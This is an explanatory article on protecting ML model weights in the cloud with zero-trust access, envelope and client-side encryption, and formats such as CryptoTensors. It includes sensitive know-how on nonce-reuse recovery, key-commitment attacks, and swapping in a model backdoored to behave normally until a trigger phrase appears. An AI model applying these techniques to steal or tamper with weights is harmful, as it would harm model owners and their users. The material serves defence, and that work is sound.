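# Zero-trust architecture for storing and serving machine-learning models in the cloud

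## What is zero trust, and what does it protect when the asset is a model?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system authenticates and authorises each request for a resource separately, whatever network it comes from. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, and authorisation determines whether that person or program may access the resource. The approach developed in corporate networks, where the resources were payroll databases, mail servers and internal websites.

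A trained machine-learning model is also a resource. Most of its value is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well, which are stored as ordinary files. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and the largest models take up terabytes. Anyone who copies the files can run the model. Many developers store the files and run the model on a cloud provider's machines, outside any building or network they control.

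### Perimeter security

The older approach, perimeter security, defends the boundary of a network and largely trusts what is inside it. It typically uses a firewall to filter traffic between an organisation's private network and the outside. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, trace this approach to the 1990s, when companies were connecting large private networks to the internet. Ward and Beyer (2014), both of Google, compare it in *BeyondCorp* to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets through the gate can reach everything. They concede that it works well enough while every employee is in a company building.

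Perimeter security works badly once an attacker is inside the network. Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment. The attacker now controls a laptop on the internal network and can connect to any server that accepts connections because they come from that network. The attacker moves from the laptop to a file server, and then to the backups. Security specialists call this lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, ranks it among the biggest challenges for federal agencies. Cloud computing adds a separate difficulty, because an organisation that stores its data with one provider and runs its programs at another has no single boundary to defend. Spencer and Pizio caution that the perimeter's advocates were less naive than later accounts made them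 out to be.

Organised opposition to the perimeter dates from January 2004, when security chiefs from large companies formally founded the Jericho Forum in Reading, England, according to Howells's *World without frontiers*. They campaigned for what they called de-perimeterisation, and the first of their published principles is that protection should suit the particular asset at risk (Jericho Forum, 2007). The group closed in October 2013, when Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced that it had accomplished its mission. The name "zero trust" caught on through Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. His *No More Chewy Centers* (2010) attacked the industry's saying that a network should be like a sweet with a hard shell and a soft middle, and urged companies to treat all traffic as untrusted, from inside or outside the network. Google came to the idea after detecting, in mid-December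 2009, the attack later named Operation Aurora. Its *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and had targeted at least twenty other large companies. The website *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* describes BeyondCorp, Google's internal zero-trust programme, as a response to Aurora, though Ward and Beyer's paper does not mention the attack.

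### NIST's definition, tenets and components

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas meant to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner regards as already compromised. Least privilege means giving each requester only the permissions that its task needs. A server that runs a model has to read the weights, for example, and has no business deleting them. Seven tenets fill the definition out:

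1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication gets the same protection, wherever on the network it starts.
3. The organisation grants access one session at a time, and access to one resource does not open another.
4. A dynamic policy determines access, using the requester's identity, the state of its device or software, and circumstances such as time and past behaviour.
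5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its equipment and software, and trusts none of it inherently.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and recur while it lasts.
7. The organisation collects data on its systems, traffic and access requests, and uses the data to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets of zero trust as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. For a later practice guide, NIST worked with 24 collaborators on 19 example implementations. The tenets cover an organisation's own work and its work with partners, but not anonymous members of the public. For a model behind a public chat service, they therefore govern who can reach the weights but offer little protection against what strangers type into the chat. They cover programs as well as people, which matters because most requests for a model's files come from software.

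A policy decision point evaluates each request against the rules, and a policy enforcement point between the requester and the resource opens or closes the connection accordingly. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which decides whether to grant access, and a policy administrator, which sends the enforcement point instructions to carry out the decision.

Ward and Beyer's account of a code-review tool at Google shows how this works in practice. An engineer's laptop sends a request to a proxy on the open internet, with a certificate that identifies the laptop. The proxy does not recognise the engineer, so it redirects the request to a sign-on page. The engineer enters a password and a second proof of identity, and receives a token. An access control engine then checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a company-managed device in good standing,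 and that both have a high enough trust level. The engine repeats these checks on every request and denies the request if any check fails. The result is the same at headquarters as in a coffee shop.

Rose and colleagues call the area behind the enforcement point, where no further checks take place, the implicit trust zone. Their example is an airport, where passengers, crew and staff all go through the security checkpoint and then have the same standing in the boarding area. A checkpoint cannot apply rules to what happens behind it, so the remedy is to shrink the zone by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects.

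If every program in a company's cloud account can read the storage that holds a model, the whole account is an implicit trust zone. A rule that lets only one named serving program read one version of the model makes that zone much smaller. The zone can't be eliminated, because some program has to hold readable weights to run them.

### The path of a model file

The 70-billion-weight model starts out in the memory of the specialised chips that train it, called accelerators (usually GPUs), which are spread over many machines. The training program can read and change every weight, and so can anyone who controls that program or administers the machines it runs on. An engineer who can edit the training code can alter the model without touching a weight file.

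Training can take weeks and machines fail, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which it can resume. Besides the model's weights, a checkpoint contains the training algorithm's working state, which can make it several times larger than the finished weights. Checkpoints accumulate on shared storage, where researchers often have broad read access because they compare and adapt intermediate versions. A thief does not need the final weights if a recent checkpoint is nearly as good. Anyone with write access can also tamper with the checkpoint from which training will resume. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists additional, less secure copies as a separate route of attack.

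Once a checkpoint passes its tests, someone enters it in a model registry, the catalogue that records versions and points to their files. An entry typically holds a name, a version number, an address and perhaps a label such as "production". An attacker with read access to the registry learns where the files are stored. Write access is worse because an attacker can replace the production model by moving its label to a different file, without changing the original.

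The address leads to object storage, a cloud service that keeps files in named containers (buckets) and delivers them over the network. The bucket's access policy determines which users and programs may read, overwrite or delete each file, and the cloud account's administrators can usually change that policy. The provider runs the disks and, by default, usually manages the encryption keys too, so the standard encryption of stored files protects against someone who steals a disk but not against the provider.

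When a server starts up, a program called a loader fetches the model's files, often leaves a copy on the local disk, and arranges the weights in memory. Anyone who controls the loader or that disk can read or replace the weights. A replaced file can make the model give bad answers. In some older model formats, it can also carry program code, which runs with all of the loader's permissions when the file is loaded.

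The weights then stay in accelerator memory, in readable form, while the model serves requests. The serving program can read and overwrite them. An administrator of the host machine usually can too, and so can the provider, unless the server runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the machine that should keep out even its operator.

RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public use through an interface, and installation on another organisation's premises. Each brings more copies of the model and more people with access to it.

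### Theft, substitution and loss

Stealing a model means copying its weights. The owner still has the files, may not notice the theft, and cannot undo it. RAND concentrates on weights because they condense everything that went into training. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

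Substitution means replacing the right model with a different one. The replacement might be a doctored copy that behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, an old version with a known flaw, or a file containing malicious code that runs when the model is loaded. Substitution requires only write permission, so a policy that tightly restricts read access to prevent theft still leaves the model exposed if write access is loosely controlled. The swap is hard to spot from outside because the service keeps responding.

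Loss of access means that the owner can no longer use the model because someone has deleted the files, locked them for ransom, closed the account or destroyed a key. The owner notices at once and can restore the model from a backup, but every backup is another copy that someone could steal. RAND recommends backup and recovery tools at its lowest security level, but its highest level rules out any alternative means of retrieving keys, so losing a key there means losing whatever it encrypted.

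### Four attackers

Cloud storage accepts requests from the internet, so an outsider with a stolen access key may be able to use it from anywhere, without breaching a firewall, until someone revokes it. The thief can do exactly what the account's owner could do, so the damage depends largely on least privilege, which limits each account to the permissions it needs.

An insider already has permission as part of a job. Kindervag describes Philip Cummings, whose help-desk job in 1999 and 2000 at a company that supplied software for US credit bureaus gave him access to client passwords. Cummings sold credit reports to a crime ring and provided a laptop programmed to download them automatically. The thefts continued until 2002, two years after he left the company, and involved about 30,000 identities. Expiring credentials and repeated checks would probably have ended the thefts sooner, but they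 do much less to stop an employee whose current duties include reading the files.

A compromised workload is a running program that an attacker has taken over. For example, a cloud project might contain a model server and a small website for labelling data, and an attacker might use a flaw in the website to take control of it. If both programs share an identity, or if the storage bucket accepts any request from within the project, the attacker can then fetch the model's weights through the website, even though the website never needed them. Zero trust improves on a perimeter most clearly against this kind of lateral movement.

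Attacks through the service provider are the hardest to defend against. The attacker may be an employee, a hacker who has broken into the provider's systems, or a government that can compel the provider's cooperation. Access policies do not stop such an attacker, because the provider's own machines evaluate those policies. NIST's zero-trust model removes the need to trust the network, but it still relies on the policy decision point and the hardware beneath it. A model owner who does not want to trust the provider has to keep the decryption keys outside the provider's control, and needs a way to check a machine before releasing the keys to it.

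### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

These attackers differ enormously in skill and money, and the scale usually used to compare them comes from RAND's 2024 report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and phishing to wiretaps, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them.

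The experts then rated the feasibility of each attack vector from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, which correspond to RAND's five security levels. RAND generally adds a countermeasure at the lowest level where the attack it addresses scores above 1, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Examples of measures for the weights | Zero-trust stage |
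|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Best-effort encryption, access logs | Traditional |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, all keys in a key management system | Initial |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people | Advanced |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Encryption during use, hardware limits on output rate | Optimal |
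| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | Optimal (carried over from SL4) |

The last column refers to a maturity model from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Traditional" is its starting stage, so SL1 requires almost no zero trust. RAND's experts singled out zero-trust architecture as one of the fundamentals at SL2, but it is one of dozens of measures. Checking each request limits what a thief can do with stolen credentials but does little against wiretaps or bribery. RAND says explicitly that investing against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

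The scale rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed far more about its lower half than its upper half. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 would already stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's report covers only theft and leaves out integrity and availability, so a high security level does not guarantee protection against substitution or loss.

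Later work extends the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to research know-how, which an employee can give away in a short conversation, identifying 44 attack vectors and defining its own five levels. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, with one-way data links between their parts. There is also now a draft standard for SL5. Outsiders can mostly only guess which level developers have reached. In an undated talk, *Security*, the speaker placed most leading laboratories at the end of SL2 and on the way to SL3, but stressed that this was a personal estimate.

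### Hashes, keys and signatures

When the attacker is the provider, or has got past an access rule, the file itself has to be protected. Spencer and Pizio report that a booby-trapped cash canister, which ruins stolen banknotes with ink, helped to inspire the Jericho Forum. Encryption similarly makes stolen weights unusable without the key.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns the 140 gigabytes of the example model into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the model produces a completely different result. Its designers also aimed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes therefore reveals whether a file has changed, if the reference hash is genuine. If an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash, the replacement file will pass the comparison.

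Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a file. It is fast enough for very large files, which makes it the natural choice for weights. The hard part is getting the key only to the server that needs it.

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. This method is far too slow for 140 gigabytes of weights, so in practice people encrypt the weights with a small symmetric key and then encrypt that key with the public key.

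A digital signature also uses a key pair. The signer combines the file's hash with a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. It does not hide the file's contents, and it is no evidence that the model is safe or works well.

A key service holds keys and performs operations with them for authorised callers, so the most important keys never leave it. Before a server can decrypt a model, it must send a request to the key service, which authenticates the server, applies a policy and logs the outcome. The key service is therefore an enforcement point for every encrypted copy of the weights, including copies the owner has lost track of. It also creates a new way to lose the model, because if someone destroys the only key, nobody can decrypt the files again.

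## How does client-side encryption keep a stored model from the cloud that holds it?

With client-side encryption, a program on the owner's machine encrypts the model's weights before upload, so the storage service receives only ciphertext, the unreadable output of encryption. A cloud provider's default encryption does not protect the model from the provider. It also does not stop a thief with stolen credentials, because the storage service decrypts a file for every caller who satisfies the access policy. Whether client-side encryption shuts the provider out depends on where the keys are.

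### Four arrangements for the keys

Cloud customers can choose among four arrangements, which differ in where the encryption takes place and who holds the key afterwards.

| Arrangement | Where encryption takes place | Who holds the long-term key | Who can obtain readable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed keys | Storage service | Provider | Anyone the storage policy admits, and the provider |
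| Customer-managed keys | Storage service | Provider's key service, under the customer's policy | Anyone both policies admit, and the provider |
| Customer-supplied keys | Storage service | Customer | Anyone with storage access and the key, and the provider during a request |
| Client-side encryption | Customer's own program | Customer, or a key service the customer chooses | Anyone who can get the data key |

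With provider-managed keys, anyone who steals a credential that can read the bucket gets readable weights. With customer-managed keys, the owner creates a wrapping key in the provider's key service and writes a separate policy for it, so a credential with storage access alone is no longer enough. The key service also logs each use, and the owner can disable the key. This protects better against outsiders and careless permissions, but the provider still runs the key service, and its storage service still holds the data key and the readable weights in memory while it handles a request.

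Customer-supplied keys travel with each upload and download. The storage service uses the key, discards it, and keeps only a check value with which to recognise the same key later. Between requests the provider has nothing it can decrypt. During a request it has both the key and the weights, so a dishonest or coerced provider could copy either. (Extortionists have used the same feature to lock owners out of their own files.)

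With client-side encryption, the owner encrypts the model before uploading it, so the storage service never handles the unencrypted version. Much of this benefit is lost in a common set-up where the owner keeps the wrapping key in the same provider's key service. An attacker who has broken into only the storage service still cannot decrypt the model, but a court order addressed to the provider covers both systems. To exclude the provider, the owner has to keep the wrapping key on its own hardware or with a second company, and release data keys only after attestation, in which a server's hardware supplies signed evidence of the code it is running.

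Encryption cannot stop the provider from seeing how large the files are and when someone reads them, or from deleting or withholding them. The provider can also return an older version of a file, which will still decrypt with the key it was encrypted with.

### Envelope encryption, step by step

Model weights can take up 140 gigabytes, too much to send to a key service for encryption. The usual method is envelope encryption, which encrypts the bytes of the model, M, with a data key, D, and then encrypts D with a wrapping key, W.

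1. The owner's program generates a random 256-bit data key D and chooses a nonce N, a number it will use only once with that key.
2. It computes (C, T) = Encrypt(D, N, A, M). C is the ciphertext, which is as long as M. T is a 16-byte authentication tag, a check value that only someone who knows D can compute. A is associated data, such as the model's name and version, which stays readable but which the tag also covers.
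3. The key service encrypts the data key with the wrapping key, E = Wrap(W, D). Many key services also generate D and return D and E together.
4. The program uploads C, T, N, A and E, and erases D from its memory.
5. A server that wants to read the model downloads all five and sends E to the key service. The service authenticates the server, applies its policy, logs the request and returns D = Unwrap(W, E) over an encrypted connection.
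6. The server recomputes the tag from D, N, A and C. If the result equals T, it decrypts C and obtains M. Otherwise it rejects the file.

The key service handles only 32 bytes per file, however large the model is, and the wrapping key W never leaves the service. Each file gets a new data key D, so a leaked data key opens only one file. The wrapped key E can be stored unprotected next to the ciphertext because it is useless without W. A thief who copies the bucket also gets E, so the model stays secret only as long as the thief cannot unwrap E.

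### AES-GCM and a 140-gigabyte file

The Encrypt function is usually AES-GCM. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a cipher that scrambles one 16-byte block at a time under a secret key. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) applies AES to long messages. It joins the 12-byte nonce to a 4-byte counter and encrypts the result with AES to get 16 bytes that look like random noise, then raises the counter by one and repeats. The model is combined with this noise by exclusive-or (XOR) to give the ciphertext. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, so applying the same noise again undoes the encryption. To compute the tag, GCM treats the blocks of ciphertext and associated data as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at a secret point derived from D, and masks the result with one more encrypted block.

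The 4-byte counter limits the length of a message. It has 2^32 values, of which GCM reserves two, and each of the rest encrypts 16 bytes. One message can therefore hold at most 68,719,476,704 bytes, or about 68.7 gigabytes, so the 140-gigabyte example model needs at least three messages.

In practice, much smaller pieces work better. A GCM tag covers a whole message, so a server reading a 60-gigabyte message must either hold all of it before it can verify any of it or start using unverified weights. With 64 MiB pieces, the server can check each one as it arrives. The 140-gigabyte model then becomes 2,087 pieces, and the nonce and tag for each take 28 bytes, adding about 58 kilobytes in total.

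Splitting the file gives each piece its own tag, so someone with write access could swap two pieces or cut off the end of the file, and each remaining piece would still pass its check. To prevent this, the program has to include each piece's position, the total number of pieces, and an identifier for the model version in the associated data.

The second restriction on GCM is absolute: a program must never use the same nonce twice with the same key. If it does, both messages get identical noise, and XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the noise out:

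C1 XOR C2 = M1 XOR M2

Reusing a nonce with the same key is especially dangerous for model files. Suppose a company adapts a publicly available model and encrypts both the original and its own version with the same key and nonce. An attacker can download the public original, XOR it with the two ciphertexts, and recover the company's private weights exactly, without learning the key. Successive checkpoints from one training run are also at risk if they share a key and nonce, because anyone who has one of them in readable form could recover the next. Nonce reuse also gives the attacker an equation for the secret value used to compute authentication tags, and anyone who solves it can forge tags under that key.

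Avoiding reusing a nonce under the same key is easy when one program writes the whole file. The program uses a new data key for each file and numbers the pieces 0, 1, 2 and so on, using those numbers as nonces. Random nonces are also acceptable, since the GCM standard allows about four billion per key and this model needs 2,087. Nonces get reused when they are fixed in configuration files or when several machines write under one key without coordinating.

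### Key commitment

A valid tag shows that nobody without the key has altered the file, but not that only one key can decrypt it. With AES-GCM, someone who chooses two keys can construct one ciphertext and tag that decrypt without error to different contents under each key. Calculating the tag is simple algebra for anyone who knows the keys, so the attacker can reserve one block and solve for the value that makes the tag valid under both. Cryptographers call this the "invisible salamanders" attack. Encryption that prevents it has a property called key commitment.

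The attacker has to build the ciphertext, so an outsider can't do this to a file that an honest owner has already encrypted, but the file's supplier can. For example, a supplier might deliver an encrypted model to a customer, whose auditor unwraps the data key, decrypts the file and finds it harmless. Later, an accomplice with write access replaces the wrapped key. The production server then decrypts the same ciphertext, whose hash hasn't changed, into a different file.

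It is awkward to make one encrypted file of model weights decrypt to two valid versions under two keys. The attacker can choose what any given stretch of the file decrypts to under only one key, and under the other key that stretch becomes noise. Each version therefore has to sit in a region that software reading the other version skips. This is much easier in an archive format that tolerates unused bytes than in a strict model format, which leaves little room for such regions.

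Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed in *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (2025), a bulletin of 17 December, that six of its published client-side encryption libraries for S3, its object storage service, lacked key commitment. The six are the libraries for Java, Go, .NET, C++, PHP and Ruby. They are exposed when they keep the wrapped data key in a separate "instruction file" instead of in the encrypted object's metadata. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14763* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a user with write access to the bucket could then introduce a new wrapped key that decrypts to different plaintext. *CVE-2025-14764* (2025), from the security company Tenable, lists the Go version of the flaw as medium in severity, with no effect on confidentiality and a high effect on integrity. An attacker could therefore use the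 flaw to substitute a different model, but not to steal the stored one.

AWS knew of no workaround, so the remedy is to upgrade. The new major versions cryptographically bind the data key to the ciphertext. This is typically done by deriving a second value from that key, storing it with the file, and refusing to decrypt with any key that doesn't produce the same value. AWS also released minor versions that can read the new files but not write them, so an owner can upgrade every server that reads files before any program starts writing the new format.

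Commitment is also easy to lose once added. In April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-6550* (2026) reported that a shared key cache in another of the company's libraries, the AWS Encryption SDK for Python, could let an authenticated local attacker bypass the commitment policy, so that a ciphertext could again decrypt to several plaintexts. The flaw was in the cache, which saves repeated key requests, and not in the cryptography.

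### CryptoTensors: encryption inside the model file

Most openly published language models now use Safetensors, a format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face that contains data but no program code. A Safetensors file begins with a readable header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of every tensor (a block of weights, typically one matrix), and the weights follow. A loader can read the header and then fetch only the tensors it needs, which is called lazy loading. General-purpose encryption treats the whole file as one long string of bytes, so it hides the header and makes lazy loading impossible.

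*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors to encrypt the weights while leaving the header readable. It encrypts each tensor in place with AES-GCM, using a separate random data key and nonce for each one. An encrypted tensor occupies the same bytes as the original, so the offsets in the header don't change. Encrypting tensors separately, rather than the whole model at once, also keeps each encryption well under AES-GCM's 64 GiB limit, since the largest tensor profiled in the paper is about 300 MiB.

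The header contains everything a loader needs for decryption. One new field identifies the encryption and signing keys and gives addresses from which to fetch them. A second holds the nonce, tag and wrapped data key for each encrypted tensor. A third contains access rules written in Rego, a policy language. The fourth holds a digital signature over the header.

To open a file, the loader fetches the signing key and verifies the header. It then evaluates the local part of the policy, which may check the device's identity or an attestation report. If this check passes, the loader requests the master key, which wraps all the data keys in the file. A remote key service receives the header and measurements of the requesting machine, verifies the signature independently, applies the remote part of the policy and returns the master key. The loader waits until the program first uses a tensor before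 unwrapping a data key and decrypting the tensor. It keeps the decrypted tensor in memory.

An owner can publish such a file on a public model hub, and an authorised user can run the model without changing the program that runs it. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the complete file but no keys, and that the key service can be trusted. The design looks sound against that attacker, but several of its choices deserve a closer look when the attacker can also write to storage or is a customer.

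Most importantly, the master key leaves the key service. In the envelope scheme above, the service unwraps one data key at a time and keeps W inside. A CryptoTensors loader that has received the master key can open every tensor in the file, and any other file that uses the same master key, without contacting the key service again. The hundreds of separate data keys therefore do not restrain an authorised user who turns dishonest. Neither does the local policy, because it runs in a loader on the user's own machine. An owner would be wise to give each model, and perhaps each customer, a separate master key.

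Tensors that the owner leaves unencrypted have no protection against change. The signature covers the header, which contains tags only for encrypted tensors, so anyone with write access can overwrite an unencrypted tensor without the loader detecting it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that users may encrypt only the proprietary or adapted parts of a model to save time, but this leaves the rest open to tampering. A hash of every tensor in the signed header would allow the loader to detect such changes, as would a separate model signature over the whole file.

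Hashes would help with the encrypted tensors too. A GCM tag prevents people without the data key from altering a tensor undetected, but a licensed customer with the key can alter one, adjust one block so that the old tag still matches, and pass the file on with the owner's signature intact.

The CryptoTensors loader has two further gaps. It uses information in the file's header to find the signing key, so a valid signature proves little unless the loader has its own list of trusted signers. It also treats a file without the key field as an ordinary Safetensors file, so an attacker could replace the encrypted model with an unencrypted one and the loader would accept it without checking a signature. A production loader should have a setting that refuses such files. Conversely, an ordinary Safetensors loader will open a CryptoTensors file and read the ciphertext as weights.

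### What the encryption costs

Zhu and colleagues tested their prototype on six Qwen3 language models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with all tensors encrypted. They ran each test 20 times on a server with 512 GB of memory and a 7,200 rpm hard disk, and compared two common libraries, PyTorch and NumPy. The table gives the mean time in seconds to load every tensor.

| Model | NumPy, plain | NumPy, encrypted | PyTorch, plain | PyTorch, encrypted |
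|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 1.7B | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.09 | 5.6 |
| 4B | 5.0 | 11.7 | 0.16 | 12.3 |
| 8B | 10.5 | 24.4 | 0.40 | 24.7 |
| 14B | 18.8 | 42.7 | 0.77 | 43.4 |
| 32B | 41.4 | 95.0 | 1.6 | 95.3 |

Encryption slightly more than doubles the loading time in NumPy and multiplies it by about 60 in PyTorch. Encrypted files take equally long to load in both, so the difference comes entirely from PyTorch's unencrypted loads, which are suspiciously fast. PyTorch loaded the unencrypted 32B model, which occupies about 65 gigabytes, in 1.6 seconds. A single hard disk of this kind reads perhaps a quarter of a gigabyte per second, so it would need more than four minutes to deliver the file.

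The operating system had almost certainly kept the file in memory from an earlier run. Zhu and colleagues don't mention caching, but even their slowest result, 95 seconds, would require reading the file much faster than the disk can. PyTorch can work directly on a cached file, whereas NumPy first makes its own copy, which explains the gap between the two baselines. None of the figures includes the time to fetch a model from storage. If a server had nothing cached and had to download 65 gigabytes over a network, the download would take up much of the wait, and encryption would increase the total time by far less than a factor of 60.

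Decryption takes up little of the loading time. Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB in PyTorch took 0.41 seconds, including 0.055 seconds for decryption, 0.185 for copying the encrypted data into a working buffer, and 0.168 for converting the result into a Python object. The prototype's core is written in Rust, and passing data to Python requires copying it. Peak memory was nearly 900 MiB for a 300 MiB tensor. For the 32B model in PyTorch, it rose from 62,000 to 186,000 MiB.

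The prototype decrypts about 5.6 gigabytes per second, so decrypting the 70-billion-parameter model's 140 gigabytes would take roughly 25 seconds. At the prototype's overall pace, loading the model would take almost three and a half minutes. Most of the difference is a software problem that a better implementation could remove, and Zhu and colleagues plan to address the redundant copies next.

Saving shows the same pattern. Writing the 32B model from PyTorch took 150 seconds with encryption, compared with 77 seconds without it. For a single profiled tensor, copying accounted for 78% of the extra time. The added metadata is negligible, at about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for the model's 707 tensors.

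Client-side encryption slows the loading of a model but has almost no effect on its speed once it is running. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, the 32B model took 112 seconds to load instead of 7.6, then produced 42.9 tokens per second instead of 43.1. Zhu and colleagues report that vLLM loading was about eight times slower on average, but their individual timings give ratios between 6 and 20. Two extra minutes don't matter for a service that starts a server once and runs it for weeks. If a service starts new servers whenever demand rises, its owner might keep spare servers running to avoid the delay.

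### Other ways to lock a model file

Zhu and colleagues also survey existing industrial formats. Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML can both run encrypted models, but only in particular formats and with their own software. Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, encrypts a model in chunks and loads it quickly from cloud storage, but Zhu and colleagues consider its key management limited. These limitations may be a smaller drawback than adopting a research prototype for an owner who already uses one of these systems.

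Other methods change the weights themselves. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that run on phones, where decrypting a complete model would use too much memory. It splits each weight matrix W (not to be confused with the wrapping key) into a sum, W = W' + L, where L captures the strongest patterns in the matrix and takes up very little space. The phone stores W' openly, while L goes into a small add-on called an adapter, part of which stays in protected hardware. Authorised users get the original performance with less than 1% more computation.

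With that part missing, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.118 on a measure of how well pictures match their descriptions, compared with 0.267 for the intact model. However, an attacker can repair much of the damage by training the model further. Training on 100,000 examples raised the score to 0.231, recovering three quarters of the loss. Ahn and colleagues describe this as still far below the original, which seems generous to their method. They say they aim for practical resistance, not cryptographic secrecy. Nothing has to run on the ciphertext of a model at rest in cloud storage, so there is no reason to accept the weaker guarantee there.

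### How long the ciphertext has to hold

A thief who copies the bucket today keeps C and E indefinitely. If the data key leaks in five years, or the wrapping fails, the thief can read the weights then. A general model may have lost most of its commercial value by that time, but a model that a hospital has adapted using patient records may still reveal something about those patients.

The cipher that encrypts the weights is the smallest concern. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic described an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, which its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the attack applies to seven rounds of AES-128. The full cipher has ten rounds, and AES-256, which CryptoTensors uses, has fourteen.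 A large quantum computer would in theory reduce the work of guessing a 256-bit key from 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still infeasible.

Wrapping is more fragile wherever it relies on public-key encryption. An owner who wants many machines to encrypt models but only one to decrypt them may wrap D with a public key. The traditional choice is RSA, whose security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a very large number. On 19 September 2026, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, found with the help of Claude, in *RSA-896*. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that this factorization was the second record in 16 days.

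Key lengths for RSA and AES are not comparable bit for bit. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook calculates that the previous record, an 862-bit RSA key, was about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. The conventional estimate for a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common size today, is 112 symmetric bits. Each symmetric bit doubles the work, so the 2,048-bit key is 2^38, or about 275 billion, times harder to break than the 862-bit one. Ivezic therefore considers it still beyond the reach of ordinary computers. The factoring record alone gives an owner no reason to worry about 2,048-bit keys.

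That comfort depends on nobody finding a better method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch will remove them. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods, but they have brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography by years, to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

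The statement does not name the affected algorithms. It recommends a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers, because these rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the affected algorithms are older public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US security agencies were similarly guarded three days earlier, describing discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

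For wrapping keys, the main post-quantum standard is ML-KEM, whose security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed a set of Anthropic's results about lattices in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the special structure of the lattices in ML-KEM. At the key sizes in use, it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. But it shows that making the keys longer adds less security than experts had believed, and the group expects others to improve the attack soon. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics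 over the long run. NIST (2026), which issued the standard, has assessed the results and remains confident in it.

An owner therefore has to choose between old methods with undisclosed weaknesses and a new one with an open theoretical question. For a stored model, it is often best to avoid the choice by having the key service wrap D with a symmetric AES key, so that the stored files involve no public-key encryption. The connection that carries D from the key service to the server still uses it, and someone who records that traffic today could recover D later, so the connection needs a post-quantum key exchange.

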